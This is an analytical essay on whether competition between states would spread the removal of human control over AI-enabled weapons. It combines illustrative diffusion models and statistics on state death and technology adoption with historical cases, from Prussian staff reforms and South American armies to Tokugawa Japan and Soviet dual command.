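| 0.5 | 39 | 24 | 9 |

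To spread the practice as fast as imitation does in the example, elimination would have to remove 18 of every 100 states without the practice each year for two decades. When both processes operate, their rates add, so elimination at 0.005 a year would shorten the 22 years by about six months.

The important number is therefore the rate of copying, which depends on how much better the practice seems to work and how readily states act on the difference. Replicator dynamics, a standard set of equations in evolutionary theory, describes this kind of copying. In these equations, a practice spreads in proportion to its advantage over the alternatives. Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* extends a model of imitation underlying these equations from an isolated population to one divided into groups. In the divided population, practices that benefit a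 group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions, and groups can combine good practices that arose in different places.

If states copy a practice at a rate proportional to its advantage, this one spreads more slowly when it lets through mistakes that officers would have caught. If those mistakes cancel half of what an army gains by no longer needing its officers' consent, the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the spread takes 44 years instead of 22. If they cancel the whole gain, copying stops. But this assumes that governments can see how well the practice works.

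How fast a practice spreads depends partly on whether others can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts two practices that a gang of lobster fishers might have. Neighbouring gangs can see antennas on boats and copy the use of radio. They cannot see a good bookkeeping system, so they may never imitate it, and it may spread only because gangs without it tend to fail. Drones are as visible as the antennas, so they could spread at something like the 22-year pace, while hidden orders that let them fire without consent could spread much more slowly.

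Fear that rivals have secretly ordered the removal of human control can undo this protection. If 10 per cent of states have removed human control but every government believes that half have, then in the example 10 per cent of the holdouts would adopt the practice in the first year instead of 2 per cent.

### If one defeat persuades everyone

The smooth curve assumes that states learn a few at a time, but a shocking defeat might persuade every observer at once. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, treat perfect rationality as a degenerate case of their evolutionary models, because all the change happens in the first generation.

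In that case the copying rate no longer matters. The time needed is the wait for the defeat plus the time to build the machines. If a decisive war has a 5 per cent chance each year and building takes five years, the average total is 25 years. That is close to the 22 years that gradual imitation takes, but the timing is much less predictable. The chance that the war comes within five years is more than one in five, and the chance that it has not come after forty is about one in eight.

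A defeat may persuade only some of the observing states. If each defeat converts half of the remaining holdouts, it takes four defeats for adoption to rise from 10 per cent of states to more than 90 per cent, or about eighty years if a defeat occurs every twenty years. Disagreement about why the loser lost could therefore delay the change by decades.

Sudden agreement among states is dangerous because it leaves no holdouts for comparison. When a practice spreads gradually, the states that adopt it can notice that those holding out may be doing better. If all states remove human control in the same five years, no army remains to show that keeping it would have worked as well. Sudden agreement could also protect human control. If an automated army lost badly because its machines attacked the wrong targets, every state watching might decide at once to keep its officers.

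Richerson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that whole institutions change this way. They write that for most of history institutions changed so slowly that individuals could hardly notice. They think change is now fast enough to notice, but peoples with the same technology in the same environment often have different institutions. Human control depends on equipment and also on institutions, including rules about who may refuse an order and who answers for a mistake, so two armies could buy identical drones and give their officers very different powers over them.

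States that act in anticipation adopt a practice without waiting for a defeat. If their weapons are already in service and need only a software change to fire without human consent, they also save most of the time needed to build new ones.

### What clan warfare implies about elimination

Anthropologists have studied places where groups die out far more often than states do. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated how often groups in New Guinea went extinct, to test whether competition between groups could spread practices that help a group. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that they found between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans died out in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7 per cent. The rate was 18 per cent among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented cases.

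These rates limit how fast elimination could work. If clans with some useful practice never die, while clans without it die at the median rate, the ratio of clans with the practice to clans without it rises by about a fifth each generation. The practice then takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans. At the highest rate it takes about 290 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. If the practice only halves a clan's risk of dying, the spread at the median rate takes about 1,150 years instead of 600. The anthropologist Mervin Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war, so few societies can have faced much stronger pressure, yet elimination would still have taken centuries.

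Turchin, who studies the growth of large societies, adds that even this overstates how often big groups disappear. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, and far fewer would have survived if peoples had regularly destroyed one another. He concludes that most of the fighting was between clans of the same people. States are more like whole peoples than like clans.

Some organizations inside a state are more like clans, however. Suppose that each year a defence ministry drops 30 per cent of the suppliers whose weapons still require an officer's consent, and keeps all the others. Suppliers whose weapons don't require consent would go from 10 to 90 per cent of the total in about twelve years, without any state dying or any army losing a battle. Elimination could then be quick, but the ministry would be responsible for it and could change its rules.

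A clan typically died out when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. They could keep their habits or adopt those of their hosts. Engineers from a failed supplier likewise bring their habits to the competitors they join or adopt new ones there, so a practice may outlive the organization that used it. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* therefore distinguishes one group's replacement of another from people's decisions to copy or join a successful group.

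### War and the growth of large states

The death rate of groups also depends on where they live. Turchin thinks mountains and thick forest kept New Guinea's wars small, so a victorious people could not spread across the island. On the open Eurasian steppe, a few peoples repeatedly spread over thousands of kilometres and displaced the local languages.

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) built a model of cultural evolution to predict where and when the largest societies would arise. They wanted to explain how people went from small face-to-face groups to huge societies of strangers, and why this happened much more readily in some regions than in others. According to Turchin, the model's results and the historical data support the idea that war was the main driver of this change.

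Models should predict where a practice spreads as well as when, because a world average may not describe any one region. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of societies on a plain and 10 per cent in the mountains have institutions that hold large populations together. Societies without these institutions die out at a higher annual rate than societies with them, by one percentage point on the plain and a tenth of a point in the mountains. After a thousand years, nearly every society on the plain has the institutions, but only about 23 per cent of those in the mountains do.

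Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, tested the idea statistically on the largest societies of Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where war was more intense, but not where land had more natural potential for farming. This is useful support because the study tested war alongside a rival explanation that many people find plausible.

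This evidence is still indirect, because Currie and colleagues used closeness to the steppe as a stand-in for intense war, and anything else that reached a region from the steppe could produce the same pattern. The later studies in this field are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, covers eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved, and six of them use the same historical databank, Seshat.

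Averages over thousands of years also hide bursts of change. In *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) find that the Seshat data show long periods of apparent stability interrupted by rapid change. They attribute the largest changes to interactions between societies, including war and selective imitation. A rate that fits three millennia may therefore be far too low for the next twenty years if those years fall within a burst, and too high if they don't.

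### A tournament that keeps changing the weapons

In the models so far, a practice stays the same as it spreads. Military practices usually improve as they spread, so a state that copies one may still be behind its rivals. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, asks why Europeans came to dominate when the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians all had early access to the same weapons. By 1800 Europeans held 35 per cent of the world's land, counting former colonies, and by 1914 they held 84 per cent.

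Part of the explanation is that weapons were only one component of what Hoffman calls the gunpowder technology, which includes everything that made victory more likely, from ships and fortresses to tactics, training, supply and administration. A ruler who bought muskets without the rest gained much less from them. The components also kept changing. Pikemen protected musketeers from cavalry until bayonets replaced pikes, which had disappeared by the early eighteenth century. A ruler who copied the whole system slowly could therefore end up with an outdated army.

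Hoffman models the wars of early modern Europe as a tournament, in which every contestant spends resources but only the winner gets the prize. He combines this with learning by doing, in which armies improved their methods by using them in war. Rulers who spent heavily on fighting one another therefore made their forces more effective against any opponent.

A simple contest, with invented numbers rather than Hoffman's equations, shows why such spending is hard to stop. Two rulers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their combined spending. If both spend 25, each wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average. If one ruler alone raised his budget to 35 or cut it to 15, he would come out only about 23 ahead, so both keep spending 25. If both spent only 5, their chances would be the same and each would come out 45 ahead. But then either could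 raise his budget to 17, win more than three-quarters of the time and come out about 60 ahead.

If rulers' learning depends on how much they spend on fighting, rulers who spend 25 each get five times as much practice as rulers who spend 5 each. Reducing the prize from 100 to 20 would cut each ruler's spending from 25 to 5. The speed of improvement therefore depends on how much rulers think they can win, even when none gains on balance from the rivalry.

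The tournament model explains why armies work hard to improve, but it doesn't predict whether they will do so by removing people. In Hoffman's cases, armies often improved by training people better. He attributes Pizarro's victories over much larger Inca forces to his men's discipline and experience, along with their swords, lances and horses. A tournament between armies with AI could likewise lead them to develop better officers, or to do without officers.

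Hoffman has a separate model for nineteenth-century Europe, where armed peace replaced much of the fighting and technology changed through research. Great powers developing military AI are in a similar position, since they have not fought one another with it. Research can make a weapon faster without revealing how an enemy would trick it, so armies that learn mainly through research may remove people from decisions before finding out what those people were preventing.

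### When states can reverse course

A government that removes human control may later restore it, after an accident or under a treaty. Another illustrative calculation adds this possibility to the copying model. States still copy one another at a rate of 0.2, but each year 5 per cent of those that have removed human control restore it. The practice levels off at 75 per cent of states, where about 4 states in 100 adopt it each year and the same number give it up, so it never reaches 90 per cent. If 20 per cent of the states using it gave it up each year, it would die out.

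Elimination makes little difference here too. If the yearly elimination rate is half a percentage point higher for states without the practice, the ceiling rises by less than one point. Fear has a much larger effect. If it raised the copying rate to 0.5, the ceiling would be 90 per cent. A treaty could therefore lower the ceiling more by reducing the fear that leads governments to copy than by persuading a few of them to restore control.

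These calculations treat all states alike, which is a poor assumption if a handful of great powers matter most. Suppose there are only four great powers, each has a 5 per cent chance a year of removing human control on its own initiative, and none ever restores it. If they ignore one another, all four will have removed it after 41 years on average. If the first state's decision instead raises the chance for each of the others to 30 per cent a year, the average falls to about eleven years. The first state moves after about five years in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the others respond.

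In Waltz's account of balancing, the other states could instead respond by finding an ally or building a countermeasure. If those alternatives kept each state's chance of adopting the practice down to 10 per cent a year, the estimate would rise from eleven years to about 23.

The models cannot establish whether the true figure for AI is 10 per cent, 30 per cent or something else, but they do show that it is more important to estimate the copying rate accurately than the death rate of states. An estimate of the death rate could be several times too high or too low without changing the result much. An error of the same size in the copying rate could change the predicted time for a practice to spread from a decade to most of a century.

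## Statistics on state survival and the spread of technology

The times calculated so far depend on invented rates. Researchers have measured how often states die and how quickly countries adopt new technology. These rates don't measure human control, but they give some idea of how much change elimination and imitation can each cause.

### How often states die

Theories like Waltz's assume that a state's first aim is survival, but for a long time nobody systematically studied how often states die or why. Fazal (2004) set out to do so in *State Death in the International System*. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, whether through conquest, long occupation or joining a federation. A state that loses a province, or whose government falls, survives as long as it still decides for itself with whom to make treaties.

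Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on the article, reports 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, 35 of them violent. About a quarter of the states died, and 70% of those deaths were violent. A country counted as a state if it had at least half a million people and some form of diplomatic recognition. The death counts are second-hand, but an error of a few deaths would hardly change the share of states that died.

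*State Death* (Fazal, 2007) starts from a higher figure, that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The two figures are compatible because most of the 202 states came into being long after 1816 and have had less time to disappear.

The yearly death rate of states is the number of deaths divided by the number of state-years, where each state adds one state-year for every year it existed. The number of states grew from a few dozen to almost two hundred over the period, so 70 is a reasonable guess at the average, which gives 13,090 state-years over 187 years. Fifty deaths is then a rate of 0.38 per cent a year, or about one state in 260, and the 35 violent deaths alone give a rate of 0.27 per cent.

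The book's figure allows a check that doesn't require guessing the average. If half the states of 1816 had disappeared by 2007, their half-life was 191 years, so about 0.36 per cent disappeared each year. Both estimates are lower than the half a percentage point of extra risk used earlier to calculate that a practice would take 880 years to spread by elimination. That calculation therefore assumed that lacking one practice was more dangerous than all the real causes of state death combined.

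### Which states die

Elimination can spread a useful practice only if the states that lack it are the ones that die. Fazal's results suggest that location matters more to a state's survival. She used event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It compares the states that died in a given year with those still alive, and estimates how much a characteristic such as having an ally multiplies the risk of death.

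Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival might prefer the buffer to stay independent, but neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each fears that the other will take it first. According to Knowt, being a buffer multiplied the risk of violent death by about 2.4. For a state with a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent otherwise, this raises the chance of violent death within fifty years from 14 to 30 per cent.

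Poland illustrates the problem, though it ceased to exist as a state before the data begin. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in 1772, 1793 and 1795. The Poles tried internal reforms and alliances, but neither preserved the state.

Fazal found that power was a poor predictor of survival. This is the hardest result to reconcile with arguments that rely on elimination, which ought to favour whatever makes states strong. But with only 35 violent state deaths to study, she could easily have missed a moderate effect of power. She also measured power by an index of material resources, which combines population, urban population, steel, energy, soldiers and military spending. The index does not include an army's rules about who may order a strike, so she did not test whether a better system of command helps a state survive.

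Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, think that being a buffer only partly explains why states die. They found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death, and argue that such disputes raise the stakes of a conflict. The dispute may be an early stage of conquest rather than a cause of it, since a government that intends to annex its neighbour will often begin by claiming its land. In either case, the danger to a state comes largely from what its neighbours want, and reorganizing its army may do little to change that.

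In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) examined strength and survival in a much larger population, which includes state-like bodies that control people and territory whether or not other states recognize them. In a review of the book, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch gives Somaliland as an example and notes that the data on such bodies go back to 1810. Lemke also defines state death more broadly, counting the collapse of Somalia in 1991 even though no other state took over its foreign policy.

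With all these deaths included, Lemke still found no relationship between a state's strength and its death, and states that won conflicts did not survive longer. If winners do not outlive losers, the elimination of states does not make war-winning practices more common, however often states die.

### Whether conquest is coming back

Fazal also found that violent state death virtually ceases after 1945. Knowt gives the risk after 1945 as about 6 per cent of the earlier risk, with other factors held constant. If all 35 violent deaths had happened by 1945, among an average of 45 states over 130 years, the yearly risk per state would have been 0.6 per cent before 1945 and 0.036 per cent afterwards. At the later rate, one of 190 states would die violently about every fifteen years.

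In her book, Fazal credits the United States with a global norm against conquest that has largely prevented violent takeovers. She warns that violent state death might become common again if American power or preferences changed. Other possible explanations include the stability of the Cold War and the rising cost of occupying a country. Which explanation is right matters for predictions, because a norm could collapse within a few years, whereas occupation would probably stay expensive.

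Since 2022, Fazal has come to think that the norm is failing. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) notes that Russian president Vladimir Putin called Ukraine "not even a state" as early as 2008. As Russia invaded in February 2022, Fazal argued in *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* that the norm's strength would depend partly on how other countries responded. In Fazal's view, the coalition that fought Iraq over Kuwait had reinforced the norm, but accepting the annexation of all of Ukraine could destroy it. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) described the norm as an already crumbling pillar of the international order.

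The norm against conquest could weaken a good deal before the rate of state death rose. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost territory but kept control of its foreign policy, so no state died under Fazal's definition.

If whatever now protects states failed completely and their risk of violent death returned to 0.6 per cent a year, about one of the world's 190 states would die violently every year. This would be a disaster for their people, but elimination would still be slow, and if the old pattern held, it would mostly remove states in dangerous places. Governments would probably change what they do much sooner, in anticipation of this threat, and the effects would appear in figures on technology rather than state death.

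### Whether competition speeds up adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, looked for effects of this kind. They note that new technology usually hurts somebody, such as the owners of an older technology, who then press the government to block it. A government that fears coercion from abroad has more reason to overrule them. Milner and Solstad argue that such threats are more common when power is spread more evenly among states, so they expect countries to adopt technology faster in those periods.

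They tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Each of their 82,567 observations is one year's growth in one country's use per head of one technology. They measured competition by how concentrated material resources were among states, using an index that is zero if all states have equal resources and one if a single state has them all.

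When concentration is one standard deviation lower (0.24 instead of 0.28), the use of a technology grows by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. At that rate, use doubles in about 12 years instead of about 16.

Two of their results support their explanation. When Milner and Solstad dropped televisions and cash machines, which are unlikely to help a state in a confrontation, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger. Countries also responded more to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated, which suggests that competition speeds up imitation.

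The main weakness is that there has been only one international system. The 82,567 observations share fewer than 200 yearly values of concentration, so anything else that rose and fell in the same years could have produced the pattern. The spread of democracy seems to account for some of the pattern. In the analysis of worldwide averages, controlling for the average level of democracy reduces the estimated effect of concentration by more than a third.

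Milner and Solstad found that earlier changes in concentration help predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that adoption drove concentration, though both could still have a common cause. Somewhat surprisingly, more direct signs of danger had little effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of military spending by neighbours and great powers added only about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly adoption.

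Their case study of Sweden illustrates the argument. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains might spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out, and the government soon decided to invest heavily. Swedes had known for some time that railways could move troops, but defence had become more urgent. In the first half of the 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

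But the war itself probably mattered more than the distribution of power. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year, far too little to explain such a reversal. A single alarming event may influence a government more than decades of gradual change in the balance of power.

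Milner and Solstad measured physical equipment but not management practices, so their results apply more directly to buying AI than to removing human control. The officers and officials whom machines would replace resemble the owners of an older technology, and a frightened government might overrule them too, but their objections may be better founded. Large Swedish landowners opposed railways because they feared the political effects of industrialization, whereas an officer who opposes a weapon that nobody can recall may be right that it will hit his own side.

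### What drove the spread of weapons

Military technology might respond to different pressures than railways and tractors do. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied how it developed over almost 10,000 years before industrialization. They used the Seshat databank to follow 373 societies in 35 areas, each area about 100 kilometres across. For each society, they recorded which of 46 military technologies it used, covering metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. They combined these into a score for each area in each century and tested what predicted the score a century later.

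The best predictor of a region's military score, apart from its score a century earlier, was the spread of iron and cavalry. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes and a language related to those of well-armed societies also predicted higher scores. Productive farming did too, though less reliably. A region one standard deviation higher on iron and cavalry had a military score about 0.05 standard deviations higher a century later. This effect is small, but most of a region's score carried over from one century to the next, so the advantage could grow to nearly a quarter of a standard deviation in five centuries.

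The size of a society and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference to its military technology. Arabia, for example, was still small in scale around 300 CE, when trade connected it to the Roman and Persian empires and it adopted much of the military technology used elsewhere in Eurasia. This finding fits Waltz's theory quite well because it suggests that a society's surroundings influenced how it armed itself more than its internal characteristics did.

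But the study cannot separate imitation from elimination, because a region's score rises whether its people invent a weapon, copy it or fall to an army that already has it. Turchin and colleagues leave distinguishing these cases to later research. They also acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could explain the relationships they found. This doubt applies especially to world population, which has the same value everywhere at a given date and mostly grew over time, so it could be a proxy for almost anything else that grew.

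Another problem for studying AI is that the data are recorded at intervals of a century, so a weapon that spread in five years can look the same as one that spread in ninety. The records also show whether a society had crossbows, but not who decided when to shoot them.

### Whether war rewards wealth or organization

Even when war spreads a practice, the armies that win may win for some other reason. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987 and compared the attackers' casualties with the defenders'. The side from the more economically developed country, measured mainly by income per person, consistently fought better, soldier for soldier.

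Earlier studies had credited democracy, Western culture or education with making armies effective. Once Beckley took income into account, education and most cultural differences no longer had a significant effect, and democracy seemed to make armies worse. Military spending per soldier also became insignificant when he included all the other factors. He concluded that rich countries, besides having larger budgets, are better at making and maintaining equipment, training soldiers and managing supplies.

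The battles are not all independent tests, because many of them come from the two world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars. Beckley tried to correct for this by using only one battle a month for each pair of opponents and by repeating the analysis on a separate collection of wars. The result held both times. But it concerns how well soldiers fight, not which side wins. A poor country with a large population can lose several soldiers for each one it kills and still win the war.

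Wealth therefore seems to help states in war more reliably than the political and cultural traits that Beckley tested. It is less clear whether a particular way of organizing command also helps, because he did not compare systems of command. Stephen Biddle, who helped assemble the battle data, argues that modern armies succeed by using cover, spreading out and letting small units manoeuvre independently. If rich countries are better able to train soldiers to fight this way, some of the apparent effect of wealth is an effect of organization. This way of fighting also leaves more decisions to junior officers and soldiers, so its success would not be evidence for taking decisions away from people.

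The link between wealth and fighting power will make it hard for governments to learn from the first wars in which one side has removed human control. Suppose rich armies remove it, poor armies keep it, and the rich armies win eight wars out of ten. They might have won just as many with their officers still in charge. To find out, observers would need to compare equally rich armies that differ in how much control people keep, and there may be no wars that allow this comparison.

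### What the rates mean for elimination and imitation

At the rate estimated for the years since 1945, a world of 190 states would lose one or two to violence in the next twenty years. Even if they died because their officers were too slow, the share of states without human control would hardly change. If they died because they lay between two rivals, the next states to die could just as easily be ones that had removed human control. State death is therefore too rare, and too loosely connected to how armies make decisions, to do much to spread the removal of human control.

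Imitation could spread automation much faster, and Milner and Solstad's results suggest that competition would speed this up moderately. If competition increased the rate of copying by the same proportion as it increased the adoption of other technologies, the 22 years in the earlier example would fall to about 17. Domestic politics could easily matter as much. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. A government under pressure from abroad may therefore still delay for years if its officers and officials resist automation, or adopt it early if they ask for it.

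## What armies copied, how soon, and what they refused

Individual cases can help explain why one army reorganized within two years of a rival's success while another took fifty, which figures on railways and crossbows cannot. In several of these cases, a government changed who could approve or stop a military decision. None of these governments handed a decision to a machine, so the cases only partly resemble AI.

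### The Prussian model in Europe and the United States

Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and led the German states to victory over France in 1870–71. Foreign officers gave particular credit to its reserve system and its general staff. Prussia conscripted many of its young men for a few years and kept them in reserve afterwards. Its general staff was a permanent body of selected officers who spent peacetime planning the next war, including the railway timetables for moving reservists to the front. France was larger and richer but had no comparable staff.

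The continental powers responded quickly. Austria-Hungary introduced universal conscription in 1868, France in 1872 and Russia in 1874. João Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) extends Waltz's theory to explain why countries imitate one another's armies. He recounts that Prussia had itself borrowed heavily from Napoleon after its defeats at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Svartman (2016), in *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense*, adds that after 1870 France copied the German staff and returned to universal conscription, but did not hire instructors from the army that had beaten it.

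The United States created a general staff only in 1903, and Britain between 1904 and 1906. A U.S. Army history treats the autonomy of the War Department's bureau chiefs, together with control by Congress, as a principal problem of army organization. When Elihu Root, the secretary of war, proposed a general staff, the army's senior general, Nelson Miles, told a Senate committee in 1902 that the existing system had carried the country through its greatest trials and that Root's was "more adapted to the monarchies of the Old World", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Defective at the Top’*.

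Some American servicemen probably died because of the delay. In the 1898 war with Spain, about five times as many died of other causes, mainly disease, as died in battle. Better planning might have saved some of them, though army doctors still understood typhoid poorly. The United States still won within four months. Waltz's explanation, that Britain and the United States stood outside the continental competition, fits this case well, since an ocean protected the Americans during three decades of delay.

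It was also unclear which part of the Prussian system had won the wars. Helmuth von Moltke directed the Prussian armies, but formally he was only the chief of staff to a royal commander-in-chief. The Germans chose a different arrangement when they organized their navy, though a foreign admirer could easily have thought this one was the reason for Prussia's success.

A general staff consists of people, but its plans can limit what a ruler can decide. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he asked his chief of staff, Moltke's nephew, to send the whole army east against Russia. By his own account, the younger Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The head of the army's railway section later argued that it could have been done. Whoever was right, the Kaiser had the authority to change the plan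 but didn't know enough to overrule the officers who had written it. This is the closest the history of the general staff comes to the loss of human control, because the Kaiser kept his formal authority but could not correct the plan in time.

### Three neighbours in South America

South American states modelled their armies on Prussia's because of its victories, but fear of their neighbours drove them to reform. Chile engaged a German captain, Emil Körner, in 1885, soon after defeating Peru and Bolivia. Resende-Santos describes Chile as the first country in the region to remake its army completely, by importing the Prussian system wholesale. In a review of his book quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Andrew Kirkendall credits him with showing how much the reforms owed to fear of neighbouring states. Chile's success had revealed how badly its army needed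 reform, and the land it had won made other countries more hostile.

Argentina had the most reason to respond, but it hired a German mission only in 1899, 14 years after Chile. It was one of the richest countries in the world, and Resende-Santos writes that its reasons for relying on its old army were not financial. According to *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*, only 30 of about 1,400 Argentine officers had advanced training or an academy education in 1893. Chile and Argentina then came close to war several times between 1898 and 1902. Argentina had watched Chile's army improve for more than a decade, but it hired German instructors and introduced conscription (in 1901, a year after Chile) only once war seemed likely.

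Brazil was slower still. It sent officers to train in Germany between 1906 and 1912 and passed a conscription law in 1908, but the law took effect only in 1916. Civilians had long distrusted the army. The states of São Paulo and Minas Gerais had militias that were better trained and armed than the federal troops, so these states had little reason to want a stronger federal army. Svartman adds that even reforming officers disagreed about whether Brazilians should serve under foreign instructors.

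Brazil copied whichever country had won last, so its model kept changing. When it finally hired a foreign mission in 1919, Germany had just lost the First World War, so it chose a French one. Brazilian officers who had trained in Germany now wrote articles supporting the French mission. Its first head, General Maurice Gamelin, later commanded the French army when Germany defeated it in 1940. In 1942 Brazil turned to the United States.

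The people who brought these methods also had commercial interests. The French contract gave France a monopoly on supplying Brazil's army with advice, weapons and equipment, and Gamelin secured orders for French industry, from aircraft to cloth for uniforms. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) distinguishes two ways news of a practice can spread, through demonstration by a successful state and through transnational social networks. In South America the two worked together, and the advisers who interpreted the lessons of European wars could profit by concluding that their clients were behind.

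Historians dispute how much these armies copied. Ibarrola Zamora argues in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra* that the Prussian model had not succeeded in Chile as early as 1885, because the government's reform plans of the late 1880s discarded Körner's first measures. William Sater and Holger Herwig conclude in *The Grand Illusion* that Chile adopted only superficial aspects of the German system and ended up with a large but ineffective army. They describe badly fed soldiers, widespread corruption and German trainers who sought profits from arms sales.

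The figures in *Military Professionalization* also suggest that it is easier to enlarge an army than to change how it chooses its officers. Chile's army grew from an average of 9,400 soldiers in 1870–99 to 24,900 in 1900–29, and Argentina's from 11,600 to 29,000. Merit-based appointment of officers, measured by a rough index, rose in Chile but did not change in Argentina or Brazil.

The reforms also changed who could threaten a government. Major revolts led from outside the state, by local elites or popular movements, fell from 22 a decade in 1830–99 to nine a decade in 1900–29. Coups and other revolts from inside the state did not become much rarer, and about 71 per cent of major coup attempts in the century before 1930 overthrew the government. Kirkendall notes that the reforms civilian governments introduced weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run. Chilean officers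 drove President Arturo Alessandri from office in 1924, and Argentine officers overthrew President Hipólito Yrigoyen in 1930.

Officers still made the decisions, so humans did not lose control in the sense used here. But the case shows how a government can adopt a stronger military force against foreign enemies and later find that it cannot command that force. A ministry buying autonomous weapons could make the same mistake, because it would buy them to meet a foreign threat, and the problem at home would appear only later.

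### Guns in Japan before and after 1853

People on both sides of the argument about technological competition, including Dafoe, have taken an interest in Japan because it seems to have turned away from guns once competition subsided. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon made their own, and within a few decades warlords were sending thousands of gunners into battle. The Tokugawa family defeated its main rivals in 1600 and the last of them in 1615, and Japan then had more than two centuries of internal peace. The new government restricted gunmaking, and Japanese guns improved little.

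In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin presented Japan's move away from firearms as a society's choice to return to the sword. He argued that samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill them, and that their government was strong enough to act on that dislike. He hoped that countries with nuclear weapons could learn from the example.

Historians of Japan have objected that the Japanese never gave up the gun. David Howell, for example, describes large numbers of firearms in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them to protect their crops from boar and deer. Lords also kept their gunners. On this account, soldiers stopped improving their guns mainly because they had hardly anyone to fight, and the government controlled guns partly to keep order. If so, the case supports the claim that weaker competition slows military innovation, but it is poor evidence that a society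 can give up a winning weapon while its rivals keep theirs.

The peace was also imposed by a victor. The Tokugawa could restrict guns because no other Japanese lord could challenge them and because Japan's isolation kept foreign armies at a distance. No authority today has that kind of power over states.

That protection ended in 1853, when an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa government signed unequal treaties with the Western powers over the next few years. It began to buy modern weapons and hire foreign instructors, but so did its domestic opponents, who overthrew it in 1868. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, twenty years after Perry's arrival. By 1893 Japan had 16 military schools teaching more than 2,600 students a year, and in 1895 it defeated China.

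Selection by elimination occurred within Japan, where the regime that had ruled for more than 250 years fell but the state survived. A government may therefore have more to fear from falling behind than Fazal's low rates of state death suggest, because its own subjects can punish it for weakness abroad.

In 1878 Japan created an independent general staff on the German model, a year after its government put down a large samurai rebellion. The historian Ernst Presseisen considered this very important, arguing that the army had stayed under unified civilian control as long as French influence prevailed. The staff's independence later helped officers to act without the cabinet. In 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to conquer the region, and the cabinet failed to stop them. As in Chile, the way of running an army that Japan copied brought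 with it a problem of political control.

### The commissar's signature

The Soviet Union provides a closer parallel to removing an approval step. In 1918 the Bolsheviks placed political commissars in the Red Army to watch over officers who had served the tsar. Under this system of dual command, a commander's order needed the commissar's signature. A person the leadership trusted could block an order from a person whose skill it needed. An officer who has to approve a target chosen by a machine plays roughly the same role.

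Soviet leaders phased out the arrangement in the 1920s, restored it in 1937 as Stalin purged the officer corps, and dropped it in August 1940, after a costly war with Finland. They brought it back in July 1941, less than a month after Germany invaded. On 9 October 1942, with German troops in Stalingrad, they abolished it again and made the commander solely responsible for military decisions.

Military disasters led Stalin to add a second signature in 1941 and to remove it in 1942. The difference by 1942 was probably that he trusted his officers more, since most of those who had survived a year of war had proved loyal and competent. If governments respond to AI in the same way, whether they remove the human check will depend on more than the danger they face. They may tighten supervision after a frightening first defeat and loosen it once the machines have a good record.

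Stalin abolished the post of commissar but kept much of his control over the army. Most commissars stayed on as deputy commanders for political affairs, who could report on a commander but no longer block his orders. The Communist Party kept its organizations in the army, and the secret police kept its own officers in it. Stalin could still dismiss a general or have him shot. Under an order of July 1942, special detachments stood behind unreliable units to stop them from retreating.

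He had replaced a check before the order with punishment after it. Punishment works on a general because he knows what will happen to him if he disobeys or fails. A commander can switch off a weapon after it attacks the wrong village, but the prospect of this will not make the attack less likely. Punishment after the fact therefore offers little reassurance about machines, unless the people who build and deploy them can be made to fear it.

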